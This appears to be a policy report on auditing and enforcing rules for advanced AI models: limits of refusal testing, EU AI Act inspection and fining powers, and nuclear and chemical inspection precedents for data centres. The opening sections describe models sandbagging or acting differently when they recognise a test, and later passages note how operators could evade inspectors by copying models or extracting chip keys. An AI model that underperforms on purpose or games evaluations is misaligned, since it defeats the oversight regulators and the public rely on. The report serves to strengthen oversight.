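A clean result leaves more room for danger than it may seem. Suppose that testers ask the model 3,000 times for help with attacking a hospital and it refuses every time. If it would really help with a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is:

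(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance drops below 5 percent only when *p* is more than about 3/*n*, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 attempts. The testers therefore can't rule out one harmful answer in a thousand. If people sent the model a million such requests, up to 1,000 might succeed. Ruling out a rate ten times lower would take ten times as many tests.

That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way with testers as with other users. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers had found higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. An AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody designed it to, because it can pick up clues that a situation is artificial, such as a hospital with no patients. It might then act more cautiously than usual or "sandbag", meaning perform worse than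 it can.

Switching off the company's logs does not prevent a model from sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, because the model still receives the test questions. Uuk cites the research group METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and warned that its testing set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also said it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

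An audit is probably weak if its results change a lot when the conditions change. For instance, the model might fail an obviously artificial hacking exercise but succeed in a realistic copy of a hospital network. A little extra training on similar problems might make it good at them, which would suggest that it already had the ability. Its written reasoning might include remarks that the task looks like a test. Or customers might report dangerous behaviour soon after the auditors found none.

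If a model scored low, testers with only API access would have little way of telling whether it couldn't do the task or was holding back (sandbagging). With the weights, they could retrain the model, or look for internal signs that it recognises tests and try to suppress them. These methods make sandbagging easier to detect, but they can't prove that it is absent.

Uuk reports broad agreement among outside testers that longer access makes audits more thorough, but the regulation sets no minimum period. Companies also update their models often, so an audit in March may be of little use for judging the version on sale in June. The Commission should at least record which version it tested and use ordinary customer accounts to check that the public is using the same one.

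### Entering a company's premises

EU competition inspectors can search a company's offices without warning. In these "dawn raids" they can also copy files, question staff and seal rooms overnight, and with a court's permission they can search directors' homes. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors returned and found one of their seals broken.

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand access to the computers that host a general-purpose model, but it relies on the provider to grant that access. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 but cannot force entry.

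The EU did create a right of entry in July 2026, but for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text. The right covers only systems that the AI Office supervises itself, such as those a company builds on its own model. AI Office officials may enter the company's business premises, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms. Agence Europe compared an earlier draft of these powers with those in competition law.

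The officials must tell the national authority before they arrive, but they don't have to warn the company. If the company obstructs them, the authority must help them, calling in the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the search is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

The AI Office could, for example, search an OpenAI office in Dublin if it suspected that ChatGPT broke the rules on AI systems. It could not order the same search to find out whether OpenAI had properly assessed the systemic risks of the underlying model. Using one investigation as a pretext for the other would be risky. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two inspections of the railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors on a suspicion that the original inspection order did not cover.

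Interviews are a similar problem. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. The new inspection power covers questions about AI systems, but Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, do not mention interviews, so an engineer could probably decline to be interviewed about a model.

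Surprise inspections are most useful for finding evidence that people can quickly delete. In a price-fixing case this is usually emails, and in an AI case it could be engineers' messages about a danger the company never reported. Surprise would help less with the model itself, which testers can study remotely. The simplest reform would be to extend the new right of entry to providers of models with systemic risk. That right would still cover only premises in the EU, and most of the largest developers keep their main offices and many of their computers in the United States. Inspectors could enter those only with American consent, just as nuclear inspectors need the consent of the states they visit.

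### Staff and money

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The two figures may overlap, but even their sum, 74, is less than half of the 160 supervisory staff that Pour Demain recommended having by 2030. In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026).

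A team of 36 has roughly one person for each company that received copyright questions in August, though other parts of the AI Office share the work. The team could perhaps manage one or two deep audits at a time. AI Founders expects enforcement to depend mostly on complaints until the team grows. Until then, a company would be fairly safe from enforcement if its model was dangerous in a way that no customer or employee had noticed.

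The Commission's enforcement against large online platforms gives a rough idea of what to expect. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months of the rules taking effect in 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. The team enforcing those rules was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was already facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of AI enforcement.

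The July 2026 amendments entitle the AI Office to "adequate resources" but set no amount, so its funding still depends on the Commission's budget, which is negotiated every year. If an extra official cost €150,000 a year, going from 36 to 160 officials would cost about €19 million a year, far less than the companies spend on a single large model. Recruiting them would be harder, since AI companies pay good testers far more than the Commission can.

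Companies could also pay for their own supervision. The AI Office can already recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but this provision does not cover models. A yearly fee, like the one the largest online platforms pay the Commission, would let the AI Office cover its costs without having to find violations.

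## Inspecting facilities across borders: nuclear and chemical precedents

Most proposals for international AI inspections borrow from two organisations that already inspect sensitive sites in foreign countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its members do not make or keep chemical weapons. Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, is less well known but gives its inspectors stronger rights than either.

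### How nuclear inspectors keep count

The IAEA's inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, depend on consent. Its Statute allows it to apply safeguards to a country's nuclear activities "at the request of a State" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to safeguards because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it.

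NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, describes a system in which each government keeps the accounts and the IAEA checks them. At a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium, it would work like this:

1. **Declaration:** The government tells the IAEA what material the plant holds and how the plant is designed. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building, looking for changes such as an extra pipe.
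2. **Accounting:** The operator measures everything that enters and leaves, and regularly takes stock of what is there. The government sends the figures to the IAEA.
3. **Seals and cameras:** Inspectors seal containers that nobody needs to open and point cameras at places where material could move. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but it shows them what to measure again.
4. **Routine visits:** Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, measure some items themselves and send samples to a laboratory.

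The accounting comes down to one sum:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 512 kg, then 8 kg is missing.

### Eight kilograms and one month

That 8 kg would be serious because it is what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235.

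In a large plant, measurement error can hide the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore supplements the plant's material accounts with seals, cameras and frequent visits to detect removals that the accounts would miss.

The IAEA also sets targets for how quickly it should detect a loss of nuclear material, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The targets are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

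When inspectors lose access, they can lose track of nuclear material, as they did in Iran. In July 2025, after attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month target and said that a check of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). By June 2026, inspectors had been kept out of the damaged sites for almost a year. That month, the head of the IAEA said the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). At 60 percent enrichment, the level Iran had reached, 440 kg contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

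Erickson, a professor of nuclear engineering, warns that inspectors who regain access to a site may not be able to work out what happened while they were away. This would be an even bigger problem for AI. Inspectors can at least reweigh uranium that is still in its container, but a company could train a model, copy it elsewhere and return its chips to ordinary work before inspectors came back.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

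Accounting for nuclear material can't reveal a plant that a government has never mentioned. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a research centre the IAEA had been visiting for years. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare more, including uranium mines and factories that make certain equipment, and must let inspectors into more places.

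Under the protocol, inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They used this right 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 field verifications. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium or plutonium particles, which are hard to remove completely.

The protocol greatly affects what the IAEA can conclude. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* reports that 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force in 2024. In 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres could not reach the stronger conclusion, because it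 would not be looking for unregistered ones.

If the IAEA still has doubts, it can ask for a special inspection, which can include places that routine inspections don't cover. It has rarely done so. In 1993 it asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the dispute went to the Security Council.

Old exemptions can also leave gaps. In 2024 the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 15 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These countries had declared little or no nuclear material and had old agreements that spared them most checks. The IAEA explains that its board tightened the standard terms in 2005, but the new terms applied only to countries that accepted them. An AI treaty that exempts countries with few chips should make the exemption expire,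 so that no country can keep it by failing to respond to a proposed change.

The biggest exemption is for the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China. They accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. Inspectors checking the most advanced AI would need to visit the United States and China more than any other countries, so the IAEA's record in places such as Canada and Japan is a poor guide to whether either would admit them.

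### What inspection costs

The IAEA does this with a fairly small staff. Its safeguards department has about 870 people, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites, according to an undated IAEA bulletin. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 countries, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

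The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39 percent of the operating budget. This money pays for inspections. The agency depends heavily on voluntary contributions for new equipment and methods, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

The IAEA's nuclear inspections give a rough idea of what AI inspections might cost. In 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, its inspectors spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 sites, an average of about 11 days per site. One estimate from that year counted about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Inspecting each for 11 days would take about 5,500 days, which a little over 100 inspectors could cover in a year at the IAEA's pace. There are more large data centres now, and AI inspectors would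 need expensive technical help, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Collecting the money on time could be harder. In June 2026 the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

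An AI agency funded the same way would depend on the two countries it most needed to inspect. It could instead charge a levy on advanced chips. A levy of $100 per chip would raise $100 million for every million chips sold and add about 0.3 percent to the price of an Nvidia H100.

### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a powerful tool that the IAEA lacks. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in that country, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse.

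The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has only 12 hours to block the inspection. At least three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accusing and accused countries don't vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if the other countries can't agree or would rather not take sides.

Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so abstaining would have the same effect as voting against. The AI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is weaker still, because either the United States or China could block an inspection alone. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. That rule would remove the two countries' vetoes, which may also be why neither would sign an agreement that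 included it.

The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site. Meanwhile, they can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to more. The country can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for instance by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting inspectors enter only a limited number of rooms of their choice.

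Five days' warning is tolerable for chemical inspections because traces can survive a hasty clean-up. At a data centre, the operator could use that time to copy a model elsewhere and wipe the drives, although moving thousands of chips past inspectors at the gate would be much harder. An AI treaty would therefore need to give inspectors quicker access to records than to the building, perhaps by requiring the operator to preserve its logs from the moment of notice. Allowing the operator to switch off its screens would also defeat much of the purpose of the visit.

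No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though members have publicly accused one another of breaking the convention. An accuser risks revealing what its spies know, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser will have helped clear the country it suspects. The accused may retaliate with a request of its own, and the Council can consider making an accuser pay if it abused the procedure. After almost 30 years without a challenge, the first one would also look like a very serious accusation. Governments have usually preferred to ask for explanations or arrange visits by agreement, as the OPCW did in Syria.

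The right to demand an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much. An AI agreement might do better to give each country a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that need no accusation, since an inspection every few weeks is much less insulting than an unprecedented one. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 such inspections each per year of the other's nuclear weapons.

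### Euratom's right of entry

Euratom is the closest EU precedent for AI inspections, because the European Commission runs Euratom's inspections itself and deals directly with companies. Six countries founded Euratom by treaty in 1957, and all EU members now belong. Its inspectors check that companies use nuclear material as they have declared. They also inspect civil plants in France, although France has nuclear weapons.

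Under Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission consults a country before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector has access "at all times" to places and data, and to people who deal with nuclear material. National officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them. If a company refuses entry, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval later. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

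Article 83 lets the Commission punish a company that breaks the rules in four ways:

- It can issue a warning.
- It can withdraw special benefits, such as financial or technical help.
- It can place the company under the administration of an outside person or board for up to four months. The Commission and the national government choose the administrator together.
- It can take away some or all of the company's nuclear material.

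In 1990 the Commission placed a nuclear fuel company in Lingen, Germany, under administration after the company mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. The company challenged the decision, but the Court upheld it in 1993.

An AI law could adapt most of this. It could let inspectors enter a data centre, speak to the engineers and get a judge's order within three days if the company refused them entry. The Commission's present powers over general-purpose models allow none of these. A temporary administrator could take charge of security at a laboratory that had repeatedly let its AI agents escape, while the company ran the rest of its business. The law could also allow a company's computing power to be taken away, as the nuclear rules allow with uranium.

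That last step would be harder to justify for AI chips, which are ordinary private property. Under the Euratom Treaty, the most sensitive nuclear materials legally belong to the Community, and companies only have the right to use them. Like the AI Act, Euratom also excludes military uses, and its inspectors may not follow material into weapons production or military stores.

### Registering chips and visiting data centres

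Two studies examine which tools AI inspectors could borrow and which they would have to invent. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how feasible AI tools are and how long they would take to develop. The dates below assume that this development began in November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

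| Tool for AI | Closest precedent | What is still missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of advanced chips and their owners | Declaring nuclear material | A law that makes owners report | Under a year |
| Visits to count chips | Routine inspections | Permission to enter | Possible now |
| Checks at the gates of data centres | Monitoring at missile factories | Shared control of gates and cameras | Under two years |
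| Sensors for power use and data traffic | Cameras and remote monitoring | Mass production of sensors | One to three years (late 2025 to late 2027) |
| Chips that prove where they are | Tracking of nuclear shipments | Keys that a government can't steal from the chip | Two to four years (late 2026 to late 2028) |
| Secure processors that check each chip's work | Tamper-proof seals | Designs that rival governments trust | Two to five years (late 2026 to late 2029) |
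| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Interviews with weapons scientists | Protection for staff who talk | Under a year |

Scher and Thiergart rate chip registers as highly feasible, while Krawec gives low marks to the similar idea of a hardware inventory for each data centre. The ratings differ because Scher and Thiergart assume governments want an agreement about as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Krawec asks what could happen soon, and no international body has the authority to demand such a list. Both are probably right, because chips are easy to count if someone has the authority to require it.

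The most feasible of Krawec's options is a database of public information about AI, covering model releases, patents and hardware shipments, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. The IAEA has a similar database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and other public material twice a day, and analysts check this material against governments' declarations. An AI database would miss whatever companies kept secret, but it could help inspectors decide where to look. Krawec also suggests that developers could volunteer more information, such as incident reports and safety test results, just as some countries tell the IAEA more than they are required to.

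A register is easiest to build at the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves and follow it to a data centre. Belfield finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls. Chips already sold would be much harder to trace, because there were millions of them by 2024 and no central list.

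Once a data centre was on the register, inspectors could check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the list and compare the electricity bill with the number of chips declared. About 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts, so inspectors could question a site that declared 50,000 but used that much power. This comparison works less well where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary computers, share a building.

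Cameras could show whether chips were moved between visits, and inspectors could monitor the exits without seeing the computers. Rivals have accepted this kind of exit monitoring before. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

A chip could also help prove its location by replying to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in a fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal must come from within 1,000 km. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the main danger is that someone extracts the key and uses it in another device near the server. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, which may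 help against smugglers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand tampering by a determined government that had physical possession of them.

Future chips could have such checks built in, as Gomes proposes. Madden explains in *Viewpoint* that the nuclear industry can already make inspections easier by planning for them when it designs a plant. Chip designers could do the same, but they would need to start well before a treaty took effect.

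### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting similar to the IAEA's. A data centre would declare what each chip did and for how long, and inspectors would check that too little time was left over for a forbidden training run.

As with plutonium, small errors add up at a large site. One H100 can perform about 6.25 × 10²⁰ operations a week. A data centre with 100,000 of them has 5.2 million chip-weeks a year. If inspectors couldn't account for 1 percent of that time:

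52,000 chip-weeks × 6.25 × 10²⁰ operations ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than three times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Chips rarely run at full speed in training, but even at 40 percent of full speed, the missing time would be enough to cross the threshold. An inspectorate would therefore need very accurate records from the largest sites, or some other way of ruling out training.

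Inspectors could test the records by repeating part of the training. The operator would save copies of the model at regular points, and inspectors would pick stretches at random, run them again with the declared code and data, and see whether they got the same model. If 1 percent of the stretches were fake, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the repeat has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Small differences between computers can also change the result slightly, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

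A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes, while a written answer of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes. If a group of 128 chips could send just 100 megabytes a second outside the group, one exchange would take more than two hours, long enough to send about 200 million written answers.

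Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody had added a faster cable. But researchers are learning to train models with much less communication, so a limit that works today may have to become tighter later.

The most ambitious tool is a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched, without revealing secrets. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips in about another year. Each government would still have to believe its rival had not hidden a back door in the processor. Any treaty signed soon would have to rely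 on visits and slower connections at first, and add these processors later.

### Talking to the staff

Interviews need no new technology, and they can uncover what a chip count would miss, such as a secret project or a test that managers told engineers not to write down. In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than half a million pages of weapons documents that it had hidden from UN inspectors.

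Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. An inspectorate could talk to a good share of them. But an engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco is unlikely to speak freely with a government official in the room, or if they could be imprisoned for revealing secrets. A treaty would need to guarantee private interviews and require members to change their secrecy laws to protect people who report violations. Few governments would do this gladly, and interviews might work much better in some countries than in others.

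### Why a model is harder to inspect than plutonium

The IAEA can account for plutonium because a theft of 8 kg leaves the plant with 8 kg less. Stealing an AI model by copying it leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors would find nothing missing. A 400-billion-parameter model can fit on an inexpensive one-terabyte drive, and a company that promised to delete it could never prove that no copy remained. Inspectors can count the chips that train and run models, but they can't keep track of the models themselves. They therefore have to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes, or rely on security that stops the resulting model from leaving the building.

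The amount of computing that inspectors need to look for also keeps changing. The IAEA has used a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium for decades because the physics of a bomb stays the same, whereas better algorithms keep making limits on computing out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a known level on a broad set of tests with less computing than before. This is sensible, but each reduction would bring more and smaller data centres under inspection. Scher and colleagues cite a yearly fall of two-thirds in the computing needed to reach a given level. At that rate, about 550 hidden chips could do in two years' time what takes 5,000 today, and satellites and electricity meters would be much less likely to reveal them.

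Different inspectors can measure the same plutonium with instruments and get nearly the same answer, but judging whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid takes time, experts and tests that other experts may dispute.

Existing technology could reduce the risk that foreign inspectors learn a model's secrets. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode in which inspectors could run tests on a foreign model without either side seeing the other's files. A digital fingerprint could confirm that the tested model is the one the company sells. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, though perhaps not ones that could withstand a hostile government.

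The first international inspections should probably stick to questions with definite answers: how many chips a site has, whether they have moved, how fast the connections between them are, and whether the operator reported its largest training runs. Inspectors could answer most of these with tools that exist or are close to ready, although a government determined to cheat might still hide a small project. Deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous could stay with specialists who have longer access to it.

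## Restricting a model and fining its provider in the EU

If tests confirmed that the model in the hospital example helps amateurs break into hospital networks, the European Commission could order the provider to fix or withdraw it. The Commission could also fine the provider through a separate procedure. An order needs fewer steps and can come first, so hospitals don't have to remain exposed while the Commission decides on a fine.

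### Ordering a change or a withdrawal

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a provider to do any of these things "where necessary and appropriate":

- meet the basic duties on general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and, for a company outside the EU, appointing a representative there (Articles 53 and 54)
- reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it
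- restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it

The list leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most capable models. If a provider had never assessed the risk of cyberattacks, the Commission could fine it, but could not order it to do the assessment without first testing the model and finding a serious concern. Otherwise, the Commission would have to go straight to restricting sales. Adding Article 55 to the list would let the Commission order the assessment directly.

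The article lets the Commission "request" these measures, but a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. For the hospital model, the Commission might begin by requiring the provider to check the identity of customers who want help with hacking, since many of them are security staff with good reasons to ask. The Commission doesn't have to try the mildest measure first, but EU measures must be proportionate, so a judge would ask why it had banned a model that a simple identity check could have made safe.

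The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission issues an order. This rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), is based on the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, but in an emergency the authority can act at once and hear the company afterwards.

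The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to competition law, where companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. Settling is quick and puts the company's engineers, rather than its lawyers, to work on the problem, but the company proposes its own remedy.

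Commitments about models are also harder to enforce than commitments about AI systems. Under the July 2026 amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the AI Office can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment about a system such as a chatbot. For models, the list of finable conduct mentions only measures that the Commission "requested", so a provider that broke a commitment could argue that the Commission had not requested the measures in it. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting the same measures when it accepts the commitment.

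### The procedure for a fine

The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out how a fining case proceeds:

1. **Opening:** The Commission opens proceedings against the provider.
2. **Preliminary findings:** It tells the provider what it believes the provider did wrong, and on what evidence.
3. **Access to the file:** The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out.
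4. **Reply:** The provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing.
5. **Decision:** The Commission fines the provider or closes the case.

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from a trade association of technology companies, asked that companies get at least four weeks to reply, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission can allow more than 21 days, and it probably should when a case rests on thousands of test results.

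Giving access to the file is difficult because it may contain secrets from several companies. In the hospital case, it could include a hospital's account of how attackers got in, or a rival developer's test results. The regulation lets outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see nearly everything, but forbids them to tell the provider what they read. This protects the secrets, but the provider's own engineers, who are best placed to spot a mistake in the tests, may see only an edited version.

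The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or turns out to have given misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The association wanted cases reopened only if significant new evidence appears. But a model's risks can change without any new evidence about the original complaint, for instance when customers connect it to new tools.

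The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten. Time spent in court doesn't count.

### Stopping a model before the case begins

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission issue emergency orders, called "interim measures", before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The order can keep a model off the EU market, so the Commission could use one if a company were days away from releasing the hospital model.

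The AI Act may not give the Commission this power. CCIA Europe argues that the implementing regulation goes too far, because the Act and the EU's product-inspection law allow such orders only against AI systems. The Act's articles on models don't mention interim measures. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed rules for tests and fining proceedings, but an order to keep a product off the market is hard to describe as a detail of either. When legislators rewrote the AI Office's powers over systems in July 2026, they also didn't add interim measures for models, and a company could argue that this was deliberate.

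The Commission has two good replies. First, Article 93 already lets it restrict a model where "necessary and appropriate", and does not require it to finish an investigation first, so an interim order could be an early use of that article. Second, competition law offers a precedent. In Camera Care (1980), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could order interim measures even though the regulation in force did not mention them, because its final decision might otherwise come too late to be useful.

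An emergency order based on Article 93 would therefore have a fair chance in court, while one based only on the implementing regulation could well fail. The Commission might also be unable to fine a provider that ignored the second kind of order, because the Act's provision on fines covers failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention orders under the implementing regulation. The Commission should cite Article 93 in every interim order.

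Uuk supports the power because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through all the products built on it. He asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures also cover models already on sale, and to allow these measures after proceedings have opened. The final regulation does neither explicitly. If customers started using the hospital model for attacks a month into the case, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 alone.

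The regulation also sets no time limit on an interim order. In theory, an initial finding could keep a model off the market for a year without the Commission having to prove its case. A sensible addition would be a three-month review, like the one that helped to save the short-selling power of the EU's financial markets agency.

### Working out the largest fine

The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the ceiling:

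largest fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million, whichever is higher

For two companies of very different sizes, that gives:

- **Turnover of €300 million:** 3 percent is €9 million, so the €15 million figure applies. That is 5 percent of turnover.
- **Turnover of €30 billion:** 3 percent is €900 million, so the ceiling is €900 million.

The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, and even a start-up with no sales could in principle owe the full amount.

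The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover rises from €10 billion in 2026 to €30 billion in 2027, a fine imposed in December 2027 could be at most €300 million, but one imposed a month later could be as much as €900 million.

Article 101 sets the same ceiling for breaking the Act's rules on models, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a requested measure, and denying access for tests. Commentaries disagree about the ceiling for refusing to cooperate, which Lawfare puts at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures appear in Article 99, where they apply to misleading information about AI systems. For the company with €30 billion in turnover, the ceiling is €900 million under Article 101, compared with €300 million under Lawfare's reading.

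A single maximum fine for both offences is the better rule. If the fine for refusing a test were at most a third of the fine for failing it, a company with a dangerous model would be better off refusing. The Commission still has to set each fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, so it would need to treat refusal as grave for the single maximum to work.

To fine a provider, the Commission must also show that it acted intentionally or negligently. A company that saw in its own tests that the model could attack hospitals and sold it anyway would clearly meet this condition, and a company that never tested for such dangers probably would too. A company that tested carefully and missed the danger might not be fined. The Commission could still order it to withdraw the model, because Article 93 does not require fault.

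A provider that has already paid the largest fine may have little reason to comply quickly. Many EU laws therefore provide for periodic penalties, which grow daily until the company complies. Article 101 mentions these in passing, but, as Uuk pointed out, neither the Act nor the draft implementing regulation specified when the Commission could impose them on model providers or how large they could be. The final regulation doesn't either. For AI systems, the July amendments allow periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover per day. For a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is about €4.1 million a day, so the penalties would pass €900 million after roughly seven months.

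The AI Office can also fine companies more heavily for systems than for models. For a banned use, such as an image generator that makes sexual deepfakes and lacks adequate safeguards, the maximum fine is 7 percent of turnover or €35 million. The company in the example could owe up to €2.1 billion.

Losing the EU market, though, would usually cost a large provider more than a fine. If a fifth of its €30 billion came from the EU, it would earn €500 million a month there, so two months off the market would cost it more than the largest fine for a model.

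### How similar powers have worked

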